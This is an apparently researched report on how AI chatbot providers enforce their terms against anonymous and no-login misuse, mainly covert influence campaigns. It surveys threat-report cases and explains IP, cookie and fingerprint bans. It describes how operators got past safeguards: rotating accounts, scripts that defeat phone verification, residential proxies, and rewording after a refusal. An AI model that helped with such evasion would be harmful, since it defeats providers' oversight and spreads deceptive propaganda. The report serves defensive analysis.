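# Enforcing an AI provider's terms against anonymous misuse of a model that needs no login

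## What is no-login access, and what does enforcing terms involve?

Companies that run AI chatbots set rules for their use and often close the accounts of people who break them. Several of the best-known chatbots, however, offer no-login access, which lets anyone use them from a web page without an account or proof of identity. This makes every kind of rule harder to enforce, but the main case here is the anonymous disinformation campaign, in which someone uses a chatbot to write persuasive text and spreads it under false names.

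Suppose a town is about to vote on a new tram line. An opponent opens a chatbot that needs no login and asks for fifty short comments against the tram in different voices, including a retired nurse and a shopkeeper. The chatbot writes them, and over the next week the opponent posts them under local news stories as if they came from fifty residents.

The company that runs the chatbot has the text of the request and the reply, plus the data a browser sends on any visit. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (September 2026 version), that data includes the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the browser's type and settings, the time of the request and details of the device. OpenAI estimates the visitor's location from the IP address. It also uses cookies, small files stored in the browser, partly to keep a visitor's preferences between sessions without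 a login.

With an account, OpenAI would also have held a name, contact details, a date of birth, login credentials and, for a paying customer, payment information and past transactions. It would also have had earlier conversations, unless the user had deleted them. Some companies also collect a phone number. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, lets users verify at most three accounts with the same number. Little of this proves who a user is, because people can give a false name and a free account has no bank card attached. But even an account with false details lets the company link today's fifty comments to the forty from last month.

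Requiring payment can give a provider more identifying information than a login alone. In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, limited image generation on its chatbot Grok to paying subscribers, after researchers had found the tool producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown. Fortune (2026) reported that subscribers with card details on file are, at least in theory, easier to identify.

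In either case, the company does not see the comments being posted. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbids users from presenting a model's output as human-written. The person who posts the tram comments breaks that rule on a newspaper's website, days after the chat has ended. The request itself could have many innocent purposes. A novelist might make it, or a newspaper testing its comment filter.

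The *provider* is the company that runs the model and sets the terms for its use. The *terms of use* are the contract that a provider says its users accept, including its rules on forbidden uses. Whether a visitor who never logs in has accepted anything is a separate legal question. An *influence operation* is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion that hides who is behind it, and a *disinformation campaign* is one that spreads falsehoods. The tram comments could be entirely accurate about fares and noise and still be an influence operation, because the deception is about who wrote them.

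In writing about influence operations, "operator" means the people who run one. In writing about AI products, it can mean a business that has a contract with a provider and builds its own service on the provider's model. From here on, this report calls the first a *campaign operator* and the second a *deployer*.

### Forms of no-login access

The simplest form of no-login access is the provider's own page, such as chatgpt.com. The provider sees both the text and the connection it came from, as in the tram case.

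People can also use a model without logging in through a deployer, such as a shop that puts a chatbot on its website and pays a provider to generate the answers. Visitors connect to the shop rather than to the provider. The shop's software sends their text to the provider under the shop's account, along with whatever else the shop chooses to pass on, so the visitors can remain anonymous even though the shop has an account. OpenAI's consumer privacy policy does not cover content it processes for business customers, and separate terms govern those customers' use.

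Some deployers deliberately hide who their visitors are. Duck.ai, a chatbot page from the search company DuckDuckGo, is a privacy relay between users and several model providers. According to DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, it removes the IP address and other personal metadata from each prompt before passing it on, so every request looks to OpenAI or Anthropic as though it came from DuckDuckGo. The providers have also agreed to delete prompts and replies as soon as they have answered, with limited exceptions. Anthropic's exceptions include keeping chats where necessary to combat malicious use. To study what people use the service for, DuckDuckGo samples messages one at a time, sorts each into one of about forty topics and discards the text, storing nothing that would link one message to another. This protects users' privacy well, but it also removes the link an investigator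 would need to see that fifty messages had one author.

The relay passes the model providers' rules on to its users. DuckDuckGo's *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service* repeats the providers' usage policies, bars deceptive uses of output and political campaigning, and reserves the company's right to cut off anyone who breaks the terms. It also says that "no one can tell" whether a given prompt came from a particular user or somebody else, and that this includes DuckDuckGo and the model providers. The tram campaign would plainly violate these terms, but nobody in the chain could identify the person responsible.

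Public testing sites also offer no-login access. On the best known, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), visitors can enter a prompt, compare answers from different models and vote for the better one without an account, up to a daily limit. TechTactician's *6 Best AI Chat Tools You Can Use Without Signing Up (2026)*, a consumer guide, warns that Arena may share and evaluate whatever visitors type. A campaign operator's text might therefore be more exposed on Arena than on an ordinary chatbot page, though the operator remains just as anonymous.

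All of these differ from an *open-weight model*, whose files anyone can download and run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 are examples. When someone runs one on their own machine, their prompts do not go to the company that made it, so the company cannot monitor their use or withdraw access. With no-login access, somebody always runs the server and can refuse requests.

Duck.ai offers an arrangement that falls in between. Visitors can use those same two open-weight models on the servers of a company called Tinfoil, which processes prompts inside a sealed hardware environment. Tinfoil could switch the service off, but its staff cannot see what it is serving. DuckDuckGo sends uploaded images and files to an outside firm that checks them for child sexual abuse material, but this check does not cover text, and the tram campaign consists only of text.

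### Who offers it in late 2026

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to visitors without accounts on 1 April 2024. In *Start using ChatGPT instantly* (2024), it said it did this to make AI accessible to anyone curious about it, and that it had added content safeguards for these visitors. Simon Willison noted in *OpenAI*, a blog post on the launch, that it covered only the GPT-3.5 model and only some markets. He thought the move made sense, since the bother of creating an account had kept a huge number of people from trying such tools at all.

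For a time, OpenAI excluded Europe apart from the UK from no-login access, according to an earlier version of its help page, *The ChatGPT home page*. According to the current version, people can now use ChatGPT without an account in supported countries, including in Europe. They can hold one conversation at a time, and lose it when they start another. OpenAI also says that access may vary by location or network, so some visitors are asked to log in before they can send anything. OpenAI can therefore withdraw no-login access from some people while keeping it for others.

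Google followed in March 2025 by letting people use its chatbot Gemini on the web without a Google account, as Android Authority reported in *Google quietly adds a low-commitment way to use Gemini* (2025). Signed-out visitors mostly get text. According to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*, they cannot generate images, upload files or switch between models, and the Android app requires an account. None of those limits matters much for the tram campaign. Google still processes data such as a signed-out visitor's IP address and browser type but does not associate it with the person's Google account, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

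By contrast, a Microsoft product manager confirmed in August 2026 that the company would require all users of its Copilot chatbot to log in, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Forcing Copilot Users To Login But Not For Copilot Search Answers* (2026). The AI-written answers in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, remained available without a login. TechTactician found in late September 2026 that Google's AI Mode, a similar search feature, also worked without a login, as did the Chinese company Baidu's assistant and a trial site where the chip maker NVIDIA hosts a large collection of models.

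Anthropic is the most explicit about wanting to know its users. It writes in *Identity verification on Claude* that responsibility with powerful technology "starts with knowing who is using it", and for some uses it asks for a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Yet Duck.ai offers one of Anthropic's current models, Claude Haiku 5.5, free and without an account. Whether people can use a provider's models anonymously therefore depends on its deployers' policies as well as its own.

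There is a reasonable privacy case for no-login access. The first advice that the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns on internet privacy, gives chatbot users is to go without an account, because this limits how much personal information a company can collect and tie to them. But a provider would want that same information about the tram campaign.

It is unclear how many people use chatbots without logging in. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 100 million when it launched no-login access, and Search Engine Land gives a figure of over 900 million for February 2026. Both are totals, and there seems to be no public figure for the logged-out share. OpenAI does monitor logged-out users separately. Its *Issues accessing ChatGPT for logged-out users* (2026) records a full outage for this group on 13 May 2026, which OpenAI resolved within about 25 minutes. This suggests the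 company could publish a count.

### The five steps of enforcement

To enforce its terms of use, a provider has to prevent what misuse it can, detect what gets through, attribute it to someone, sanction them and then keep them out. These steps depend on identity to different degrees, and "identity" can mean either recognising a visitor as the same one who came yesterday or knowing who that visitor is. Much of enforcement needs only recognition, which helps providers because even account holders may have given false names.

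Prevention needs neither, because a model that refuses to invent fifty residents refuses everyone, whether or not they have logged in. The drawback is that the provider judges the request without knowing its purpose, so a novelist gets the same refusal as a campaign operator.

Misuse is harder to detect when it is spread across many conversations. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI says it uses automated systems and human review to find content that breaks its rules. A reviewer can see the whole set of tram comments and become suspicious if they all come from one conversation, but if they come from fifty, each looks like one resident wanting help with one comment, with nothing objectionable in it. *Coordinated use* means many sessions or accounts that look separate but serve one campaign. To find it, a provider has to connect the sessions through their content or through an *identifier*,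 which is any signal that lets it recognise a returning user, such as an account, a network address, a cookie or a device profile.

Attribution is the part of enforcement that depends most on identity. It involves concluding that the same party was behind a group of sessions, then identifying that party. A provider may manage the first step but never the second. The first may be enough to block the campaign, but a lawsuit or a public accusation needs the second.

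A provider can impose the mildest sanctions, withholding a reply or ending a session, without knowing anything about the user. OpenAI also reserves the right to suspend or terminate a user's access or to delete the account. Deletion presupposes an account, and so does the process for bringing a legal claim under OpenAI's US terms. Before OpenAI files most kinds of claim against a user, it must attempt an informal settlement, and it undertakes to begin by writing to the email address associated with the user's account. The person who wrote the tram comments has no account, so OpenAI has no address to write to.

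Accounts are most useful for keeping a banned user out, which requires recognising them when they return. To return, a banned account holder must at least open another account. Where the provider verifies phone numbers and limits how many accounts can use each one, as Anthropic does, a campaign operator who needs many accounts also needs many numbers. These requirements make *ban evasion*, which is returning under a new identifier after a block, slower and more expensive but not impossible. On a page with no login, the provider has to compare each new visitor's network address, cookies and device profile with those it has blocked, and a campaign operator who has changed all of them looks like any other first-time visitor.

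## What have account bans achieved against influence operations?

Account bans have cut a number of influence operations off from a provider's model, and the investigations behind the bans have taught providers a lot about who runs such campaigns. There is much less evidence that the bans stopped the campaigns. Several operators came back with new accounts or started using another provider, and most of the campaigns seem to have had small audiences anyway.

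Almost all of the evidence comes from threat reports, in which a provider describes misuse it has found and stopped. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, a figure that includes hackers and scammers as well as influence operations. Providers usually grade a campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. A Category One campaign stays on a single platform and finds hardly any audience beyond its own accounts. A Category Two campaign is on several platforms but still has little outside audience. A Category Three campaign has reached some real communities on several platforms, and a Category Four campaign has had its material carried by mainstream media.

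### The "cyber special operations" account

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. She had publicly criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The user wanted to post and amplify negative comments about her and to attack her position on immigration, partly by sending Japanese politicians complaints from invented foreign residents. The plan also included stirring up anger over the cost of living, accusing her of far-right leanings, turning attention to American tariffs and spreading cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the model refused to advise on any of this, and the user went quiet.

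At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on a campaign against Takaichi that was already under way. The campaign it described followed five of the six lines in the plan, leaving out Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the campaign had also asked Japanese influencers for support and launched a set of hashtags, one of which meant "right-wing symbiont".

OpenAI's investigators searched for the hashtag and found it in small quantities on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October, alongside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections. In November, a variant in more idiomatic Japanese appeared with the same memes. One YouTube channel had posted the same video under both versions, which suggests that the operators had corrected their own Japanese. One Pixiv account had marked four of its five cartoons as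 AI-generated, but none of this material appeared to come from OpenAI's models. The user's status reports mentioned Chinese open-weight models running on local machines, and one named DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used them.

Almost nobody saw the campaign. By 28 November, none of the YouTube channel's videos of Takaichi had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. Little of this can be credited to the refusal or the ban, because the campaign's material came from elsewhere and, according to the user, social media platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within the first few days.

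The user asked ChatGPT for help with the Takaichi plan, but mostly used the model to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. According to one report, the operations had 300 staff in a single province. Another listed more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. The user also described offline work, such as officers posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law.

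OpenAI was able to check some of these claims. The user said that colleagues had spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a rumour in 2023. The user also mentioned a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which published dissidents' personal details. That name was the logo of a site that in 2024 OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation. Other claims, especially those about offline events, remain unverified.

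OpenAI concluded that the user had links to Chinese law enforcement and banned the account. Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on its intelligence team, called the case unusual for how much it revealed about Chinese strategy, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). The ban disrupted the operation only slightly, since it removed one person's writing aid from an effort with at least hundreds of staff. The case was far more valuable as a source of intelligence, nearly all of which came from what the user had typed into that account.

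### How routine office work exposed two campaigns

Another Chinese campaign, which OpenAI named Data Center Bandwagon, revealed itself in much the same way. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts that asked, in Chinese, for short English comments and images in which data centres were driving up ordinary Americans' electricity bills. One request was for comic strips based on a story in a real regional newspaper about a grid operator's capacity auction, in which power plants bid to be available in future years. Accounts posing as Americans posted the results on X next to links to genuine news coverage.

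OpenAI banned the accounts after judging that the users probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. The users had written prompts in Chinese asking for comments in American voices, and had connected through VPNs, which hide a person's location, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. Stronger evidence came from a series of work reports they asked ChatGPT to write or edit, since millions of people write in a second language or use a VPN. The reports described how to build and maintain believable Facebook personas, including by holding backup accounts in reserve. The users also asked for code to automate logins on several social media platforms. OpenAI found no meaningful sign that the comments had spread beyond the campaign's own activity.

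OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a case that began with AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel. The users prompted ChatGPT in Russian, mostly asked for posts in English, and told it to hide any linguistic trace that they were Russian. OpenAI then found the posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram.

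One of the users also used the same account for other jobs, including designing logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asking for summaries in Russian of what those channels had been doing. The account's activity linked all the channels to one user. Some had shared the Institute's posts, but others would have looked unrelated to anyone who saw only Telegram.

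OpenAI did not need ChatGPT's records for the rest of the investigation. It examined 36 articles from the Institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, including a paper on migration published under the name of an Australian food scientist. It banned the accounts and placed the campaign at the low end of Category Three, mainly because the Telegram channels had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. ChatGPT had written none of the website's content, so the ban took away the Institute's copywriting tool but did not affect its articles or its "sovereignty index" of countries.

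### Why a ban may not change a campaign's reach

A Russian case from February 2026 is close to a natural experiment on what determines a post's reach. OpenAI banned a set of accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian media network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user had generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. Views ranged from 57, on an account with 827 followers, to more than 150,000, on an account with over 600,000. Six tweets is a tiny sample, but they came from the same prompt and model, so the difference in views is most likely due to follower counts.

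A ban from ChatGPT does not remove any of those followers. The people behind the account also did not appear to be short of money. One of them used ChatGPT to prepare a set of proposals for interference campaigns in Africa, and the most ambitious had a budget of up to $600,000 a year, enough to pay for many tweets produced without ChatGPT.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same pattern with radio. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to prepare daily material for a local station, Radio Lengo Songo. An investigative group had reported that the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation, created the station. When Claude refused a request to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, the user switched to claims from anonymous sources. Anthropic rated the operation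 Category Four because the station broadcast the material every day and local news outlets carried it. The company removed the account, but the station had been on the air since before Claude existed.

Bans probably do the most good when they come before a campaign has an audience. Anthropic banned a French advertising agency that had used Claude to fill about 70 fake local news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, changing its politics to suit each client. More than 250 fake X accounts commented on the articles. Anthropic found little response from real readers, rated the network Category Two and said it had acted early enough to stop an audience from forming. That may well be right, although many fake news sites fail to find readers even when nobody intervenes.

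Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that campaign operators from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia used AI for research, drafting and translation, but that the group had not found the resulting text in circulation. In 2025, the group had reported that malicious users of Gemini mostly wanted to be more productive. Google disables the accounts it catches. But failing to find a text is weak evidence that nobody posted it, because people edit what a model gives them. OpenAI twice found articles online that matched ChatGPT's output except that someone had removed the em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing.

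### Campaign operators who came back

In October 2024 OpenAI wrote about an operation it called Stop News, which originated in Russia and looked like the work of a marketing company. A year later OpenAI said it had banned a new set of accounts working for the same operation. Their output had appeared on websites posing as the same African and British news outlets as before.

The users had begun asking for far fewer images and putting more effort into short videos. They typically pasted in a long Russian text and asked ChatGPT to turn it into a video script, translate the script into French, and write a description and hashtags. In the most elaborate cases, they split the script into two-sentence pieces and asked for a prompt for each, apparently to use in another company's video generator. An AI-generated newsreader then delivered the scripts on YouTube and TikTok.

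Public exposure may have caused the fall in images. OpenAI cites a finding by VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, that the operation's use of AI images had "fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta published their findings. But the operation itself did not shrink by as much. The newsreader was on TikTok by January 2025, about three months after OpenAI's first report, and by the following summer one of its videos had 63,300 views. OpenAI does not say when the new ChatGPT accounts opened, so outsiders cannot tell how long the first ban kept the operation off ChatGPT.

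OpenAI lowered the operation's grade from Category Three to Category Two because the first estimate had been too high, not because the ban had reduced the operation's audience. The original grade was based on apparent partnerships with British websites. Later research showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operation had exploited technical flaws to add its articles without the sites' knowledge.

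Other campaign operators have been found using a second provider. Anthropic's first threat report describes a commercial network that sold influence as a service and had links to an actor that OpenAI had banned in 2024 under the name A2Z. OpenAI presents this as threat actors moving between models, but the actor might have used both providers from the start. The companies' publication dates do not show when it opened an account with either.

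In the Kenyan case, OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offending on ChatGPT. Anthropic investigated and found a user producing political tweets in batches of exactly 50. The user supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people, much like the fifty invented residents in the tram example. Many of the posts praised the energy minister for halting a rise in electricity prices. The user did this work for a living, and applied the same template, word for word, to advertising for Kenyan shops. Anthropic rated the campaign Category One and removed the account and "the organization behind it", although it never learned the real identities of the people involved.

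A ban also leaves a campaign's social media accounts running unless the platforms act too. After OpenAI banned a small Chinese network that had been attacking the Philippine president and Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement, part of the network kept operating on X, where the Philippine news site Philstar independently found it.

Some users plan for bans by using many accounts. Anthropic attributes 29 Claude accounts to a single actor in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh, who rotated through them to produce fake Bengali news. A program called "fake_news_3.py" requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, and generated at least 1,500 headlines in total. Anthropic banned the accounts but expects the user to open more, so it has also set up automated checks for behavior the accounts had in common.

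Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen this on a larger scale among hackers. One group with links to China tried to use a freely available script that opens paid AI accounts and immediately cancels them, and reportedly gets through phone verification as well. Google says such tools insulate their users from account bans. The group was spying rather than spreading propaganda, but an influence operation could use the same tools and would then lose very little when an account was banned.

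### What the accounts revealed

Providers in these cases relied on the details people gave when they signed up and the record of what they did afterwards. The sign-up details were less useful than one might expect. They helped in one hacking case, where the email address behind a ChatGPT account was reportedly the same one that had sent phishing messages. But three Iranian state-aligned operations got past Anthropic's checks with VPNs and foreign phone numbers. Anthropic identified them largely because the users kept mentioning where they worked and their documents had the institutions' names in the footer.

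Operators seem to be careless in this way because they come to use their accounts for everyday office work. OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes people who mass-produced posts on Chinese political themes and also used ChatGPT to draft their internal performance reviews. One of them told the model that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department.

The table lists what the account contributed in each of the main cases. Its last column is an inference about what the provider would have seen if the same people had made the same requests in separate sessions without logging in.

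| Case | Evidence from the account | What separate logged-out sessions might still show |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber special operations | The refused plan, the later status report and many others, all from one user | The hashtag and the website's name, if the user pasted in the same status reports |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Comments, work reports and requests for code in one cluster of accounts | Chinese prompts for American comments; a work report with nothing tying it to them |
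| International Burke Institute | One user's logos, channel summaries and posts for the Institute side by side | Posts that name the Institute; channel summaries with no visible link to it |
| Rybar | Batches of tweets alongside business plans for the network | The same match between tweets and X accounts, but not the plans behind them |
| Stop News | A group of new accounts working for an operation already known | Text that matches the operation's websites, with no accounts to group or ban |
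| Kenya | Political and retail work by the same user over several sessions | A single request for 50 tweets that should look spontaneous |
| Bangladesh | 29 accounts with the same program and batch format | Nothing in this form, because the program used Anthropic's API, which requires an account |
| Iranian operations | Account data, and repeated mentions of employers and locations | An employer's name or a document footer in a single conversation |

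A careless user can therefore expose a campaign in a single logged-out session. The status report on Takaichi named the campaign's hashtag, which would have been enough to start a search no matter who had pasted it in. Without accounts, however, the provider would lose the connection between sessions. It might have guessed from the wording that the refused plan and the status report had the same author, but the account made this clear.

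Linking requests to the same user matters most when no single request looks bad. OpenAI says that much of the activity it investigates falls into a "gray zone", where translating a text or building a website might be innocent or part of an abuse, and that it therefore looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. In the Burke Institute case, ordinary requests for a logo and a summary of a Telegram channel became evidence because the same user was also writing the Institute's posts.

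### Which campaigns the reports leave out

The providers choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its own "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. The reports give no figures for the campaigns a provider missed or the users it banned by mistake. Without those figures, nobody can work out what share of influence operations gets caught, or whether that share is rising.

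The published cases probably also overrepresent careless operators. Many of them wrote prompts in Chinese or Russian for posts in English, connected through VPNs from countries where the service is blocked, and discussed their employers with the chatbot. The opponent of the tram line would do none of that. A local resident who writes in their own language about their own town, and wants fifty comments once, gives an investigator very little to notice.

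Outside tips confirm that providers' own systems miss some operations. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report from outsiders, the Kenyan one from OpenAI and the Central African one from the investigators who had exposed the radio station. Meta gave OpenAI the lead for one of the Russian cases in OpenAI's February 2026 report, and for the Chinese network described in *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (OpenAI, 2025) that argued both sides of divisive American debates. This sharing is encouraging, but Meta can supply a lead only if the campaign has reached Facebook or another platform that Meta watches.

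Providers also have their own interests in investigating influence operations. Alongside Data Center Bandwagon, OpenAI reported a second Chinese campaign whose associated X accounts had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI links these accounts to the campaign because they repeatedly amplified its posts and accounts from both groups quoted the same tweet within hours. That is reasonable evidence of coordination, but OpenAI was investigating an attack on itself and might not have looked as hard at an attack on someone else.

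The low reach reported in most of these cases also calls for caution, because companies can miss some of what an operation posts. Anthropic says it loses sight of an operation once the content leaves its platform, and must then rely on public searches and on what other companies share. Those searches work best when the text was posted unchanged and is still online. OpenAI acknowledges that its picture of the Takaichi campaign was probably incomplete because platforms had already deleted so much of it. Still, several companies and outside researchers have examined many campaigns and rarely found large audiences, except where the operation already owned a popular channel or could get its articles into the press. That finding is probably sound for campaigns that get caught.

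### No published case involves logged-out use

Every influence operation in these reports used accounts or, in a few cases, paid developer access, and none involved using a chatbot without logging in. This is unsurprising for Anthropic, since Claude requires an account and the main anonymous route to its models is a relay such as Duck.ai. The absence of such cases is more notable at OpenAI and Google, which have both offered no-login access for well over a year.

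The closest case involves hacking. According to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT*, a Russian-speaking group developed Windows malware through one-off ChatGPT sessions, each under a temporary email address and each making a small improvement to the code. Using accounts like these is barely different from having no account, but OpenAI still connected the sessions and banned the group. Successive versions of one program are probably easier to match than fifty comments in fifty different voices, though, so we can infer little from this case about the tram campaign.

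One explanation for the missing cases is that serious campaign operators have no reason to go without an account. Free accounts are easy to get under a false name, and they offer saved conversations and better tools, which are useful to someone writing propaganda all day. Another is that operators do use no-login access but providers cannot tell, because nothing links one session to the next. Providers may also notice some of this misuse but leave it out of their reports, which are largely about bans, because there is no account to ban. The published record would look much the same in each case.

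The first explanation is quite persuasive for large, sustained operations like those in the reports, but much less so for a person with one afternoon's work to do. OpenAI could probably settle some of the question itself. When Meta sends it a batch of suspicious posts, OpenAI could search recent logged-out conversations as well as accounts for the same text, and publish how often it finds a match.

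## What is left to ban when there is no account?

Without an account, a provider can still block a network address, a cookie, or a browser and device profile. It can also require proof that the device is genuine, or set a test meant to stop bots. A determined campaign operator can get around most of these quickly and cheaply, and an address ban often blocks dozens of innocent people too. Bans still catch careless people and make automated misuse more expensive.

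### Network addresses and the people who share them

Every request to a website carries an IP address, which the site uses to send its reply. The provider can easily block an address by adding it to a list and refusing every request from it. This works well when the address belongs to a single household, but many addresses are shared under IPv4, the older of the internet's two numbering systems. IPv4 has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the registries that hand them out had used up their unallocated stock by the early 2010s. Internet companies responded by putting many customers behind one address.

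*One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed, researchers at the website delivery and security company Cloudflare, explains how this works. A home router gives each phone and laptop a private address, then replaces it with the household's address when traffic leaves the house. With *carrier-grade address translation*, the internet company also replaces the addresses of many households with a single public one. Its equipment keeps track of which reply belongs to which home, but a website receives only the public address. People who use a VPN usually know that they are sharing an address, but customers behind carrier-grade translation didn't choose to share one and are mostly unaware of it.

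*Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) measured how common it is for many subscribers to share one IP address, using the logs of a company that serves web content from machines around the world. One household's traffic is jagged, but the combined traffic of many households forms a smooth daily wave. The researchers therefore looked for addresses whose traffic had a strong 24-hour rhythm and could be largely reproduced with three simple waves. To find out how many households produce such a pattern, they added together traffic from addresses known to serve one subscriber each. It took between 45 and 160 of these addresses, depending on the network, so an address that passes the test generally has at least 50 to 100 subscribers.

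In a week of July 2025, only 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses met the threshold for being counted as shared, but they carried 41.1% of all IPv4 traffic. The true share is probably higher, because the threshold excluded doubtful cases. If chatbot visitors resemble other web users, a provider that bans the address behind an abusive session will quite often block many other people who use the same address.

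The harm also falls unevenly. Heavily shared addresses carried 29% of IPv4 traffic in Europe and 32% in North America, but more than half in Asia and Africa, and 97% in Somalia. This is largely because organisations in North America and Europe received the biggest blocks of addresses decades ago.

Cloudflare's customers limit the rate of requests from carrier-grade NAT addresses, which many people share, three times as often as from other addresses. Yet Giotsas and Fayed found no sign that the shared addresses send more automated traffic. The median share of requests that Cloudflare labels as bots is almost identical, at 4.8% and 4.7%, and the mean is lower for the shared addresses. Websites probably limit these addresses more often because a hundred people browsing normally look like one person browsing far too much. A chatbot provider that allows each address a fixed number of free messages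 would also mistake many ordinary users for one heavy user.

Cloudflare built a classifier that recognises shared IP addresses, with 98% accuracy in testing, so that websites can treat them more leniently. This is fairer to the other people using a shared address, but it also helps a campaign operator who happens to be on one, because the provider will tolerate more from that address before acting.

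IPv6, the newer numbering system, largely removes the problem because it has enough addresses to give every household its own block. Hsu and colleagues found that heavily shared blocks carried only 5.6% of IPv6 traffic. But about half of the heavily shared IPv4 traffic from ordinary internet companies came from connections without IPv6, and the figure was more than 80% in Africa. IPv4 address sharing is also still increasing.

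A ban on an IP address may also remain after its target has stopped using that address. Internet companies reassign addresses from time to time, so the ban can end up blocking a stranger. A campaign operator can also get a new address just by switching from home Wi-Fi to mobile data.

### Household connections for rent

A campaign operator who needs many addresses can rent other people's. A *residential proxy network* sends its customers' traffic through devices in ordinary homes, so the traffic appears to come from the address of a family's television box, for example, instead of the customer's. Some of these devices are sold with the proxy software already installed, and others get it when their owners install an app without knowing what it contains.

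In January 2026 Google moved against IPIDEA, which Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) described as one of the largest of these networks. According to The Hacker News (2026), IPIDEA advertised 6.1 million addresses, with 69,000 new ones every day. Those are a seller's figures and may be inflated, but Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026) reports that Google saw more than 550 threat groups using the network in a single week. Their activities included information operations, crime and espionage.

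Google used legal action to take down IPIDEA's web domains and shared intelligence with other companies. This removed millions of devices from the network, although CyberScoop noted that it impaired only part of the infrastructure. In July Google acted against another network, NetNut, which had at least 2 million devices. Google (2026) reports that when a proxy company loses its own devices, it starts buying capacity from competitors and becomes a reseller, so its customers may hardly notice the loss.

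Routing traffic through household devices weakens address bans. When a provider blocks one address, the campaign operator can move to another, leaving the block on someone's home connection. Google warns that owners of these devices may find their own traffic flagged or blocked. A provider also can't dismiss such an address as suspicious, as it might one from a data centre, because it belongs to a real household that may use the chatbot itself.

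None of this shows that campaign operators use rented connections to reach chatbots without logging in. The published cases mention VPNs more often. But these connections are available to rent, and a provider can't do much about that alone.

### Cookies and browser profiles

A cookie identifies a visitor far more precisely than an IP address does. On a first visit, the provider's site gives the browser a random identifier, which the browser sends back on every later visit. Banning that identifier affects few innocent people, mainly those who share a browser on a family or library computer. But the visitor can delete the cookie in seconds, or open a private browsing window, which starts without the old cookies.

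Cookies also expire. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of tracking research by Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, reports that Safari deletes cookies after seven days if a script on the page set them, while Chrome, Firefox and Edge have no such limit by default. Some sites get around deletion by rebuilding the identifier from other traces in the browser. A 2022 study cited in the survey found 1,150 of the 30,000 most popular sites using browser profiles to do this. A provider could enforce bans the same way, but it would also be tracking every innocent visitor who had cleared their cookies for privacy.

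A *browser profile*, often called a fingerprint, is a combination of details that a script reads from the browser, such as the screen size, time zone, languages and graphics chip. It doesn't depend on a stored file. The combination may be rare even when each detail is common. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (Berke, Bacis and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 such details from 8,400 people in the United States and found that 60.2% had a profile nobody else in the sample shared. A ban aimed at someone else's profile could also have blocked people in the other 39.8%, because they shared theirs with at least one other person.

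That 60.2% is probably too optimistic for a popular chatbot, because a visitor's profile is more likely to match someone else's when there are more visitors. An earlier study of a French news site, which Berke and colleagues cite, found that only 33.6% of more than 2 million profiles were unique. It used somewhat different details and a more uniform population, so sample size doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of weekly users, and many own the same few phone models.

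Profiles also change by themselves, for instance when a browser updates. In research cited by Berke and colleagues, half of the browsers studied changed profile in less than five days and 80% in less than ten. A ban on an exact profile would often lapse within a week even if the campaign operator did nothing. A provider can follow a changing profile by accepting partial matches, but this will also ban more innocent people.

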